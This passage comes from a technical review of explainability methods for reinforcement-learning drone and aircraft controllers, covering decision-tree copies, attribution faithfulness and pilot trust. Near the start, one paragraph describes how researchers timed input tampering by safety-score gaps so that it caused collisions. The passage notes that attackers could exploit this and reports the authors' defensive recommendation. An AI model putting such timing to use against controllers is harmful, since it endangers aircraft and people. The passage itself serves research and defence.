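With ten routes and the nearest three aircraft as input, the split reduced collisions from 59 to 10 in 500 flights and made the flights 46% longer. The filter probably accounts for much of both changes, because the two parts add up to the same total as before, so in principle the split alone doesn't change which manoeuvre the controller chooses. Wang and colleagues didn't test a split controller without the filter, so their results can't confirm this. The filter also discards below-average manoeuvres in empty airspace, where all nine are safe, which may explain part of the delay.

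The researchers illustrate the explanations with two situations. In the first, no other aircraft was near. The safety network rated all nine manoeuvres about equally, so the progress scores determined the choice, and the aircraft sped up and turned right. In the second, other aircraft were close. The progress network favoured speeding up and turning left, towards the target, but that manoeuvre had a very low safety score. The safety network favoured turning right, away from the target. The aircraft sped up and kept its heading, which neither network had rated highest. The two scores show that this was a compromise, but someone who saw only the command might think that the controller had ignored the traffic.

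The safety scores also showed which moments mattered most. Wang and colleagues tampered with the aircraft's inputs only when the safety network scored one manoeuvre much higher than another. Tampering with just these steps, a quarter of the total, caused as many collisions as tampering with all of them. An accident investigator could use the same signal to choose which moments of a flight to examine. An attacker could also use it to choose when to tamper, though this timing method had little effect on the controllers with a single Q-value. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that such a system be explainable but closed to outside access while in use.

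Each part is itself a learned estimate, and one published value is clearly wrong. In the first situation, the safety value was 0.1352, but the true value can't be above zero because safety rewards are never positive. The error is more than a quarter of the penalty for coming too close. In the second situation, the value was −0.0013. The network ranked the two situations correctly, but its values can't be used to measure risk.

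Errors like this could affect an explanation as well as a choice. Suppose the true safety value of the left turn at the tree were −1.0, the same as the right turn. The drone would still turn left, because its network estimates the left turn's value at −0.7. The explanation "left was safer" would match the network's calculation but would be false.

### Copying the network into a decision tree

Suppose a drone is approaching a pole. The first question in a decision tree might be whether the nearest surface ahead is within 6 m. If it isn't, the drone flies straight on. If it is, the next question is whether there is more room on the left than on the right. The drone turns left if there is and right if there isn't. This tree has five nodes, two of them questions and three of them commands. Anyone can trace the path to a command and see which answer would have changed it.

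A decision tree that copies a trained network is a surrogate. Saulières counts 34 works that build readable surrogates of policies trained by reinforcement learning, and half use decision trees.

The obvious method is to record the network's flights and fit a tree to the record. But if the network always starts to turn 8 m from a pole, the record has no examples of a drone that is 3 m away and still heading straight for it. A tree that turns slightly late will take the drone into just such a state, where it has no examples to go by. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this in an algorithm called VIPER:

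1. Fly the network, and record each state with the manoeuvre that the network chose.
2. Give each state a weight, equal to the Q-value of the network's choice minus the Q-value of the worst manoeuvre.
3. Draw training examples from the record in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree to them.
4. Fly the tree. For each state it reaches, run the network to find out which manoeuvre it would have chosen, and add that to the record.
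5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, and keep the tree that does best in tests.

The weights in step 2 focus the tree's training on states where a wrong choice matters most. With the invented Q-values for the drone near an obstacle, the weight is 8.1 − 5.6 = 2.5. Over open ground, the best manoeuvre might score 9.0 and the worst 8.9, which gives a weight of 0.1. The state near the obstacle is then 25 times as likely to be drawn as a training example. Wang and colleagues used a similar comparison between the best and worst manoeuvres to time their tampering.

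The method of flying the copy and correcting it comes from an older algorithm, DAGGER, which treats all mistakes alike. Bastani and colleagues found that weighting the mistakes made the trees about ten times smaller. Their trees matched the original networks on three small tasks that don't involve flying: balancing a pole on a cart, the video game Pong, and a simplified version of Pong.

The trees had up to 1,000 nodes, because Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted a policy that a computer could check. One tree had a perfect score at simplified Pong, but the checking program found a starting position from which the tree would lose, and the researchers had to lengthen the paddle slightly to fix this. Size is more of a problem for human readers. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through VIPER's deeper trees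 themselves, even though a computer can always list the rules behind a command.

Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, tried to keep the tree small by training it directly instead of copying a network. Their algorithm adds a question only if it would raise the expected future reward by enough to justify a larger tree. In a simulated environment, the resulting policies did at least as well as those of earlier tree-growing methods, with fewer nodes. Training the tree directly avoids any mismatch between it and a network, but the tree has to learn the task by itself. Bastani and colleagues found that an earlier method of this kind couldn't balance the pole on the cart.

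### How a copy can agree 99% of the time and still crash

Researchers usually judge a copy by its agreement with the original, also called fidelity:

agreement = states in which the copy and the network choose the same manoeuvre / all states tested

In a hypothetical 20-minute flight, a drone makes 12 decisions a second, or 14,400 in total. It meets four poles, and the network issues about 30 turn commands to avoid each one. For the rest of the flight, the network commands "straight on". A decision tree that has no questions and always commands "straight on" would disagree with the network on about 120 decisions, so it would have 99.2% agreement but still hit the first pole.

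Bastani and colleagues prove that choosing the policy that agrees most often with the expert can mean choosing one that earns no reward. They construct a task in which the expert earns a reward of T, where T also sets the length of the task. One simple policy earns nothing, even though the share of steps on which it disagrees with the expert shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. Another disagrees on a share that doesn't shrink, but earns all but a fraction of a point of the full reward.

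They also give a measure that avoids this. It takes the Q-value of the network's choice minus the Q-value of the copy's choice at each step of a flight by the copy. If the Q-values are exact, the expected sum of these differences over a flight equals the reward that the copy loses compared with the network. At the obstacle, choosing right instead of left loses 0.2 and flying straight loses 2.5, while agreement counts each as one mistake. Developers who want something simpler could report agreement separately for states near obstacles and count how often the copy crashes in flight.

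### Soft trees for keeping aircraft apart

Guo, Zhou and Wei (2022), in *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning for aircraft separation assurance*, also worked with simulated aircraft, which fly along crossing routes and slow down, hold their speed or speed up every 12 seconds. They copied two trained networks, D2MAV-A and D2MAV-NC, in two busy pieces of airspace and relied on overall agreement to judge the copies.

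They used soft decision trees. An ordinary node compares one input with a cut-off, but a soft node multiplies every input by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of taking the left branch. This makes a tree of a given depth more flexible but harder to read. Here is how often the trees agreed with the networks over 100 simulated episodes:

| Network | Airspace | Ordinary tree, 3 levels of questions | Soft tree, 3 levels | Soft tree, 6 levels |
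|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2MAV-A | A | 74.3% | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| D2MAV-A | B | 59.3% | 79.0% | 88.2% |
| D2MAV-NC | A | 76.6% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| D2MAV-NC | B | 89.0% | 94.7% | 97.7% |

Guo and colleagues compare these figures with the 33.3% that a random choice among three actions would score, which is too easy a standard. A soft tree with a single question has two end points, so it can recommend at most two of the three actions, but even this tree agreed with D2MAV-NC in airspace B 88.9% of the time. The network therefore made little use of at least one action. The reward penalises changes of speed, so the network probably held speed most often. A fairer comparison would be with a tree that always recommends the most common action.

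For D2MAV-A in airspace A, even the best soft tree chose a different action from the network in more than one in five decisions. In those cases, the tree would have explained an action the aircraft did not take. The researchers tested the trees on the networks' decisions but did not let them control the aircraft, so the figures don't show whether the trees would keep aircraft apart.

For pilots and air traffic controllers, Guo and colleagues shorten the explanation to one input per question, the one with the largest weight. In their example, an aircraft slows down near an intersection, and the explanation lists its distance from its own destination, the third intruder's distance from its destination, and the distance to the closest intruder. Only the last is an obvious reason to slow down. The weights also don't change after training, and every decision passes through the first question,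 so "distance to destination" would head the list for every decision this tree explains, whether or not it had any influence.

For certification, they used a different method, which slightly shifts each aircraft's position and speed and measures the effect on the network. Combining this with the actions D2MAV-A chose revealed some simple patterns. An aircraft between two others on the same route tends to speed up when the one behind gets closer and slow down when the one in front gets closer. When two aircraft on different routes approached the same intersection, the nearer one sped up and went first in three of four examples. A certifier may find such rules more useful than a path through a soft tree, but four examples are far too few to rely on.

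### Why measured distances suit a tree better than images

Decision trees suit aircraft separation because the network's inputs, such as the distance to an intruder, already mean something to people. With a depth image, each question in the tree would concern a single pixel, such as "does pixel 10,412 show less than 6 m?", and a pole would cover different pixels if the drone moved slightly.

To check whether anything in a patch of 20 by 20 pixels is within 4 m, a decision tree needs one test if the software has already computed the shortest distance in the patch, but with only the pixels it may need 400, one for each. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) describes a corresponding division of methods, with heat maps for networks that receive images and decision trees for mimicking networks more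 generally.

The usual remedy is to turn the image into a few named quantities first. Bastani and colleagues gave their decision tree for Pong the positions of the ball and paddle instead of the pixels, and they consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems. For a depth image, software could compute the shortest distance in each of nine sectors, which people can easily check. But if a second network has to recognise trees or wires, part of the explanation depends on how that network works. If it detects an obstacle that isn't there, the decision tree could still show clearly which rule made the drone turn, but not why the obstacle was detected.

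Two other features of current drone controllers, memory and continuous output, make them hard to copy as trees. A tree has no memory, so it would need some record of the recent past to copy a network that does, like the one on Dutta and colleagues' drone. VIPER also requires a fixed set of manoeuvres, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* points out, so it can't copy controllers with continuous output.

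Fuzzy rules are better suited to continuous commands. A fuzzy rule can apply partially instead of being either true or false. Suppose one rule is "if the pole is near, turn at 40 degrees per second" and another is "if the pole is far, don't turn". At 4 m, the pole might count as 0.75 near and 0.25 far. The command is then 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 0 = 30 degrees per second, and it changes smoothly as the drone approaches. Saulières lists four works on learning policies of this kind. In one, the rules are trained in a learned model of the surroundings, and errors in that model can lead to the wrong rules.

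In *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*, Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) used measured quantities to analyse policies for simulated drones without building a tree. Their delivery drones climb and descend through layers of dense city traffic, and should stay at least 50 m from other drones horizontally or 7.62 m vertically. The researchers trained four policies, each controlling a different combination of vertical speed, horizontal speed and heading. They then plotted each policy's average command against the time until the closest approach to another drone and the predicted horizontal distance at that moment.

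The policy that controlled only vertical speed changed its commands sharply at a predicted distance of 50 m, which an engineer could write down as a rule. The other three showed no sharp change there and adjusted their flight even when the predicted distance was greater, although nothing in the reward directly encouraged this. Groot and colleagues had expected all four policies to respond mainly to whether a conflict was predicted, and they revised their understanding after seeing the maps. They link the early adjustments to a reduction in secondary conflicts, which occur when avoiding one drone creates a conflict with another. They suggest that adding this behaviour to a conventional avoidance algorithm would improve it while keeping it explainable.

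Each map averages over dozens of other inputs, so it may not describe any particular decision well. The researchers plotted only the size of heading changes, because left and right turns would have cancelled out. These maps therefore show when the drones tend to turn, but not why a drone turned left rather than right.

### Which one should fly?

A developer with a network and a readable copy has to decide which of them will control the drone.

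If the decision tree flies the drone in place of the network, its explanations are faithful, because the path through the tree is what produced the command. The developer can then judge the tree by its own collisions instead of its agreement with the network. An engineer could also point to the branch behind a particular turn. This restores part of the link between behaviour and code that aviation standards require, but only part, because the cut-offs still come from training and not from a written requirement. The developer also has to accept the tree's performance. In Bastani and colleagues' tests on small games, the tree performed no worse than the network, but those results are little help in predicting how much performance would be lost on a drone that flies through a forest using depth images.

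If the network flies the drone, the drone keeps the network's performance, but the tree copied from the network may choose different commands. The two are most likely to disagree in unusual states, because the tree was built from few examples of them, and these are often the states that an accident investigator has to explain. Running the tree alongside the network would take very little computing power, and the drone could log every disagreement so that an investigator would at least know which commands the tree can't explain.

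For drones that receive one another's positions and speeds by radio, it seems worth trying to fly the tree first, since the inputs are few and people already understand them. For controllers that work from depth images, the case for flying the network is stronger, but if the network is flown, the copy's explanations need independent checks.

### Trees that explain a safety override

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave the network unreadable and explain only what it isn't allowed to do. Their decision trees describe an onboard guard, which blocks actions that carry too high a risk according to a model of the surroundings. The guard sorts every state in the model into one of four classes:

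| Class | Situation | What the guard allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action has an acceptable risk | All actions |
| Critical | Some actions are too risky | The others |
| Dangerous | Every action is too risky, but nothing has gone wrong yet | Only the least risky action |
| Unsafe | The safety rule is already broken | Nothing |

The explanation is split into three stages to avoid one very large tree. Suppose a vehicle is 4 m from an object and the guard blocks it from keeping its speed. The first tree shows that the state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. The second shows that the guard allows only braking below 5 m. The third shows that if the vehicle kept its speed, it would be 2 m from the object at the next step and would then hit it within two more steps even if it braked.

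Rieder and colleagues applied this to a grid with holes, to simulated motorway driving and to a taxiing aircraft, but not to drones. In the most complex motorway case, the guard was a table of 232,216 entries. A single decision tree for that table had 555 nodes. Splitting the explanation into stages gave a first tree of 57 nodes and second-stage trees that averaged about 45.

In the taxiing case, the aircraft has to stay near a centre line and can turn 5 degrees left or right at each step. Its heading may differ from the line by up to 20 degrees. (The limit on its distance from the line is 0.8 m in the main text but 80 decimetres, or 8 m, in the appendix. Only the second fits the published tree, which has a cut-off at 40 decimetres.) In the first tree, the guard has to intervene if the heading is more than 12 degrees off. For example, an aircraft 15 degrees off would reach the limit with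 one more turn the wrong way. If the heading is less than 12 degrees off and the aircraft is more than 40 decimetres from the limit, every action is safe.

Splitting the explanation helped less here. On dry ground, the first tree had 21 nodes, compared with 39 for a single tree. On slippery ground, where steering sometimes turns the aircraft too far, the first tree had 33 nodes, compared with 37 for a single tree.

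Unlike the trees of Guo and colleagues, these trees classify every state in the model correctly, so they always match the guard. They can still misclassify real situations if the model is inaccurate. In the most complex motorway case, inaccuracies in the model led to a few crashes during training despite the guard. The small trees also depend on people to supply useful quantities, such as the distance to the limit at the current heading. Rieder and colleagues measured how understandable the trees were by counting nodes and did not test them on people.

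The taxiing case explains a guard with no trained network behind it, because the simulator's code was not available for training one. Even with a network, the decision trees would cover only the actions the guard blocked. For the drone at the tree, they could show that the guard had blocked flying straight on. If the guard had allowed both turns, they couldn't show why the network chose left.

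## Do the explanations describe what the network really does?

Two engineers can apply the same attribution method to a drone's left turn, without arithmetic errors, and still disagree completely about whether a tree influenced the turn. An explanation can also look right while depending very little on what the network has learned. Most of what researchers know about these failures comes from image classifiers and video games, but they apply to drones too, and a drone team can check for many of them.

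### A tree that scores zero

In the earlier two-input example, the network commanded a turn of −16 degrees per second (to the left) with a tree ahead and the goal off to the right. With open ground and a goal straight ahead as the reference, the depth image scored −27 and the bearing scored 7. A second engineer might instead pick a reference image that already contains the tree.

| Reference image | Command for the reference | Score of the image | Score of the bearing | Sum |
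|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 4 | −27 | 7 | −20 |
| The same tree | −20 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The network and the flight haven't changed. When the reference image includes the tree, switching to the actual image doesn't change the command, so the image scores 0. The bearing scores 4 because it moves the command from −20 to −16. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the tree was irrelevant to the turn.

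Few engineers would choose such a reference on purpose, but they could come close to it by accident. If the reference is a sample of images from flights through a dense wood, most of those images contain a tree, which shrinks the score of any particular tree. Default settings can cause a different problem in integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along the path from the reference to the actual input, because the reference is typically all zeros. That is a black picture in a photograph, but in a depth image it represents a wall touching the lens (unless the software uses zero for "no reading"), so the tree would count as extra open space.

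Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, tested integrated gradients with two references on several standard datasets. An all-zero reference generally did worse than one that set every input to its minimum. They point out that knowing in advance which reference is right for a task requires strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

The best reply is that a score is a comparison with a reference, and it is well defined once someone states both sides. "Why −16 rather than 4?" and "why −16 rather than −20?" are different questions with different correct answers. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it only helps readers who know the reference, and a pilot who reads "turning left, obstacle ahead" doesn't know it. A certifier could ask for the scores under several sensible references and accept only the conclusions that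 hold under all of them.

### Scores that always add up

Shapley values add up to the change in the command by definition. The total would match even if the reference were unhelpful, so this doesn't test the explanation.

Some approximations force the total to match. The network that Beechey and Şimşek train to predict Shapley values doesn't produce scores with the right total, so they add a correction afterwards that spreads the shortfall equally over the n inputs:

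corrected score = raw score + (required total − sum of raw scores) / n

Suppose the raw predictions for the drone are −18 for the image and 2 for the bearing. They add up to −16, but the total must be −20, so the correction subtracts 2 from each score, giving −20 and 0. The total is now right, but the true scores are −27 and 7, so the explanation wrongly gives the bearing no influence.

Beechey and Şimşek prove that the corrected scores are exact if the predicting network is flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution. Neither condition is certain in practice, so a developer should record the shortfall before correcting it. A large shortfall means the predictions are poor, but they can also be poor when the shortfall is small.

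### Inputs that no drone would receive

Attribution methods feed the network mixtures of actual and reference values, some of which can't occur in flight. If a network receives five successive depth images and the method replaces only the third, a tree vanishes for a fraction of a second and reappears. If the method replaces individual pixels, half a trunk may hang in the air. Such scenes never appeared in training, so the network's commands in response to them may have little to do with how it flies.

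Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, trace the problem to the SHAP software's assumption that the inputs are independent. They name He and colleagues' drone study among the work that implicitly relies on this assumption. To fix the problem, they average over matching real situations, as described earlier.

That remedy has a cost, because an input that the network ignores can receive credit. Imagine a drone that always flies slowly near trees and fast over open ground, and spends half its time in each. Its turn command depends only on the image: −20 near a tree and 0 elsewhere. Here are the average commands when only some inputs are known and the drone is near a tree:

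| Known inputs | Averaging over real situations that match | Substituting values independently |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −10 |
| Image | −20 | −20 |
| Speed | −20 | −10 |
| Both | −20 | −20 |
| **Resulting scores** | Image −5, speed −5 | Image −10, speed 0 |

Slow flight always coincides with a tree, so knowing the speed is as informative as seeing the tree, and the two inputs receive equal credit. Replacing the speed sensor in response would achieve nothing.

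*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) defends avoiding undefined states, even though this can credit inputs the network doesn't use. The researchers argue that neural networks tend to use every input a little, so truly irrelevant inputs are rare, and that commands for undefined states can't be interpreted. They also accept that the choice may depend on the user, who has to understand the assumption behind it. For an investigator who wants to know what produced a command, crediting an unused input seems the worse error. A simulator can avoid much of this dilemma by rendering the same scene without a tree, for example, which gives the network a complete, possible image.

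### Pictures that survive without the network

Heat maps are persuasive when they highlight what a person would have looked at. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests on image classifiers to see how much such maps depend on the network.

One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heat map each time. Since this destroys what the network has learned, a map that explains the learning should change. The other test trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it had to memorise. The network got over 95% of its training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

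Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, the method Hong and colleagues used on their drone controllers. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without a trained network.

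The result for integrated gradients, which matters more for drones, was mixed. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised many layers of a network. The ranking of the pixels stayed similar to the original when they ignored the signs of the scores, but when they kept the signs, the similarity fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Adebayo and colleagues explain that such methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the shape of the input can dominate the map.

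DeepSHAP similarly multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference, so any pixel that is the same in both scores exactly zero, whatever the network. With open ground as the reference, only the tree's pixels differ, so even an untrained network would produce a tree-shaped map. The shape is therefore no evidence that the policy has learned about trees. The signs of the scores are better evidence. Hickling, Aouf and Spencer found opposite signs on the two sides of a column, which random weights would be unlikely to produce. Rajbhandari and colleagues dropped the signs from their maps of obstacle edges, so it would have been valuable to compare their four trained networks with an untrained one.

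Later work narrows the criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepSHAP's maps do change when the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the test depends on the data and the task. When each image held two objects and different networks learned to classify different ones, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and so passed the test. A depth image containing a single tree is closer to the original tests, where a method can appear to work by highlighting the only object present.

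*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to a new image classifier, whose maps changed greatly under random weights. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses, but passing the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Such maps can still credit the wrong pixels.

*Explainable AI*, by the engineering researchers Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), recommends SHAP for design and certification. But it also warns that "explainability can be illusory" and calls for measures of the explanations' faithfulness and stability.

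### Moving the enemies

Randomizing a network's weights can test its heat map, but not people's interpretation of the map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested such interpretations for game-playing agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. They first searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on heat maps, only three of which had further experimental evidence.

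Atrey and colleagues then tested some plausible explanations by changing the game itself. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and the heat map is bright there, so observers conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways. If the explanation were right, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, its brightness depended on where the tunnel was, and it did not reappear in the same form when they mirrored the whole scene.

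In Amidar, a maze game, the agent has to avoid enemies, and nearby enemies seemed brighter on the map. The usual explanation of how drones respond to obstacles is very similar. The researchers recorded 1,000 frames and found at most a weak link between an enemy's distance and its brightness. When they moved enemies nearer or further away, the correlations were practically zero, between −0.06 and 0.04.

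In a third experiment, Atrey and colleagues altered the score displayed on the Amidar screen, which was often as bright in the maps as the agent's own character. They changed the number in four ways, such as resetting it to zero at intervals or making it count down. The agent played worse by different amounts, but the brightness of the score followed almost the same course each time. The maps correctly showed that the display mattered, but they were little help in predicting how a change to it would affect play.

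The heat maps may accurately record which pixels affected the output, and the error may lie in interpretations that people add, such as "the agent aims at tunnels." The experiments don't rule this out, and they cover only two games. But a drone's operator always receives the map with an interpretation. "Turning left, obstacle ahead," for example, suggests that the turn would be sharper if the obstacle were closer. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to form hypotheses and then testing them with experiments, which seems right for drones too.

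### Explaining a command and explaining a collision

Suppose a drone hits a tree. A third of a second earlier, the network commanded a hard left turn, and the attribution correctly identifies the tree as the reason for the turn. The explanation is faithful but useless to an investigator, because by then no turn could have prevented the collision, and the mistake was to keep flying straight two seconds earlier.

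Even at the right moment, the cause of a command may not affect the result. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that turns left at a junction because of a road sign, when left and right are equally good. The sign explains the turn but not the vehicle's performance, which would have been as good without it. Similarly, if the drone went round a tree on one side because of where its goal was, the bearing to the goal could score highly for the turn but have no effect on safety.

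Explaining the critic network's forecast instead doesn't help. In a small grid world where the best move is always north, researchers scored the inputs to the forecast. The agent's row scored −0.5 in one square because it showed that the agent was further from the goal than average. Yet the agent would have gone north and earned the same reward without knowing its row, so the row helped predict the outcome without influencing it.

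Scoring an input's effect on the outcome requires hiding the input and letting the agent act. Hiding it for a single decision is poorly suited to drones, as an earlier section explained. Beechey and colleagues (2023) also define a version that hides the input for every decision, so v(S) in the Shapley formula becomes the expected total reward when the agent has only the inputs in S throughout.

For a drone, collisions would be an easier quantity to interpret than reward. With invented figures from simulated flights:

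| Inputs available for the whole flight | Flights ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Depth image | 5% |
| Goal bearing | 60% |
| Both | 6% |

The image lowers the collision rate by 35 points if added first and by 54 if added second, so its score is the average, −44.5. The bearing raises the rate by 20 or 1, so it scores 10.5. Its score is positive because a drone that knows where its goal is, but can't see, flies straight towards it through the trees. The researchers found something similar in a simulated taxi. Information about the destination made the taxi perform worse before it had collected its passenger, because it became more likely to drive there too early.

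These experiments used small games with fixed sets of actions. The largest, a 4 by 4 version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states, was near the limit of exact calculation. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues extended the theory to continuous commands, but without a worked example, and their definition would give misleading explanations for a drone. When an input is hidden, they use the average command over all situations that match the remaining inputs. Suppose a drone facing a tree turns left at 30 degrees per second if its goal is on the left, and right at the same rate if its goal is on the right. If the goal's bearing is hidden and both sides are equally likely, the average is zero and the drone flies into the tree. The bearing would then be credited with preventing the collision, even though either turn would have avoided it. Choosing one of the two turns at random, and sticking to it,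 would fix this case.

### What no score of this kind can show

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that some failures are unavoidable for a large family of attribution methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, so switching to another method in the family would not remove them. These methods are "complete", meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the reference output. They are also "linear", meaning that if the output is a sum of separate effects, each input's score depends only on that input's effect.

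A case with one input shows the main idea. The input is the tree's distance to the right of the drone's path, now 1 m, and the reference is a tree 5 m to the right. With only one input, completeness fixes the score as the actual command minus the reference command. Here are three invented networks:

| Network | Command, tree at 0.8 m | At 1.0 m (actual) | At 1.2 m | At 5 m (reference) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
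| A | −12 | −10 | −8 | 0 | −10 |
| B | −8 | −10 | −12 | 0 | −10 |
| C | −12 | −10 | −8 | −10 | 0 |

A and B have the same score, but when the tree moves closer to the path, A turns harder and B eases off. A and C behave identically when the tree is near its actual position, but their scores differ. C's score is zero even though small movements of the tree affect its behavior.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide which of two ways a network behaves near the actual input, for example whether it turns harder or less hard as the tree approaches. For each behaviour, take the network for which the share of correct decisions is lowest. The two shares add up to at most 1, and tossing a coin already gives a total of 1. The proof requires that the possible networks include functions made of a few straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks do, and that the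 reference can lie outside the neighbourhood of the actual input.

To test whether these worst cases occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods based on the network's behaviour near the actual input, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

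These image experiments scored single pixels, but we wouldn't expect one pixel of a tree trunk to determine a drone's turn. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests scoring groups of inputs. It shows that when inputs are correlated, ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions, while grouped ones can succeed. Scoring the whole tree as one group makes more sense for a drone, but Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to groups, so it still isn't safe to infer from the scores what happens when the tree moves.

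A better defence is that Shapley values divide up the output's difference from a reference, rather than predict the effect of small changes in the input. The theorem shows that people can't safely read "the tree scored −27" as "the drone will turn harder if the tree is closer", but it doesn't show that Shapley values divide up the difference wrongly. The networks of Gross and colleagues acted alike but had different input rankings, which suggests that the comparison of A and C isn't only a mathematical curiosity.

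The proposed remedy is to change the input many times and run the network each time. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. At 0.05 seconds per run, the speed of Hickling, Aouf and Spencer's network, that would take about 17 minutes. Testing the effect of moving a single tree takes far fewer runs. If the turn command can't change by more than 60 degrees per second for each metre the tree moves, testing a position every 5 cm determines the command everywhere in between to within 1.5 degrees per second. But such a limit is hard to establish for a real network.

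### A test that an explanation could fail

A drone team could use the same approach to find out whether its explanations are any good:

1. Save several hundred moments from simulated flights, most of them near obstacles and no more than one from each encounter.
2. Produce the explanation for each moment, and write down a fixed rule for turning it into a prediction.
3. Move or remove the obstacle, leaving the drone's position, speed and goal alone, and render a new depth image.
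4. Predict from the original explanation whether the command will shift left, shift right or stay within, say, 2 degrees per second.
5. Run the network on the new image and count the wrong predictions.

Fixing the rule beforehand stops the team from reinterpreting an explanation to fit every result. For an attribution, a natural rule is that removing the tree will cancel its score. In the running example, the score of −27 predicts that the command will rise by 27, close to the actual rise of 30. If the reference image also contains the tree, the score of 0 predicts no change, so the test would reveal the bad reference. An attribution doesn't predict what happens when the tree moves half a metre unless the team adds an assumption. The test should count that as a missing answer, because operators will want to know what happens in such cases.

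The errors mean little without something to compare them with. Suppose a team tries 500 moves:

| Basis for the prediction | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| The command stays the same | 260 |
| The drone turns away from the nearest surface | 110 |
| The explanation | 105 |

In this invented result, the explanation makes only five fewer errors than a rule that anyone could state without looking at the network, and that difference could easily be chance. If the explanation made 40 errors instead of 105, it would clearly contain information about this particular policy.

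Moving an obstacle can change more than the team intended. For example, moving a tree may uncover a wall, and the drone may respond to the wall. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. Careful scene design can reduce the problem. They also warn that repeated changes work poorly on networks with a memory. For a controller like Dutta and colleagues', the team would have to replay the preceding seconds with the tree in its new place, so that the memory matches the scene.

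Tests of this sort have been rare in explainable reinforcement learning. The 2022 review by Hickling and colleagues cites an earlier survey that covered 25 papers and found disappointingly little testing. Saulières notes that counterfactual explanations, which would give the most direct predictions, are under-represented in the field.

None of the drone studies described so far reports such a count, though one may exist elsewhere. Fan and colleagues came closest because their simulator can already make the necessary changes to a scene. To run the prediction test, they would also need to generate explanations and record the turn command before and after each change.

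## Do explanations help the people who operate drones?

An explanation can predict a drone's commands well and still not help the pilot, who may have no time to read it or may take it as a reason to stop checking. EASA hopes that explanations will help end users trust a system, but trust is useful only if it is warranted, meaning that users rely on the controller when it is right and step in when it is wrong. People can like a system, or accept it at work, without being able to do either.

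Suppose a controller makes 1,000 avoidance turns, 10 of which would end in a collision. One pilot never intervenes, while another stops most of those 10 but also interrupts some safe turns.

| | Bad turns stopped | Good turns interrupted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot who never intervenes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99.0% |
| Pilot who sometimes intervenes | 8 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 96.8% |

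The pilot who never intervenes makes more correct decisions than the one who does, but loses ten drones instead of two. A study of warranted trust must therefore count missed errors and needless interventions separately, and include cases where the controller is wrong.

Surveys of attitudes can't show whether people would overrule an AI at the right moments. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports an EASA survey in which aviation professionals rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for eight hypothetical uses of AI, such as supporting pilots when they abandon a landing. Two thirds rejected at least one of the eight. According to Sampson (2025), in *Aviation industry cautiously optimistic about AI, finds EASA survey*, 231 people took part in January 2024 and the average rating was 4.4 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint. The survey measured how welcome these uses would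 be, but none of them involved collision avoidance, and the respondents didn't operate any of the systems.

### Two seconds

A drone flying at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 20 m away will hit it in two seconds. The pilot has less time than that, because the drone needs room to stop. If it can lose 5 m/s of speed every second, its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m

where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. Braking therefore has to begin within one second. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the pilot and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, the pilot has 0.7 seconds to notice the problem, decide what to do and press a button. At four words a second, an ordinary reading speed, that is enough time to read two or three words and do nothing else.

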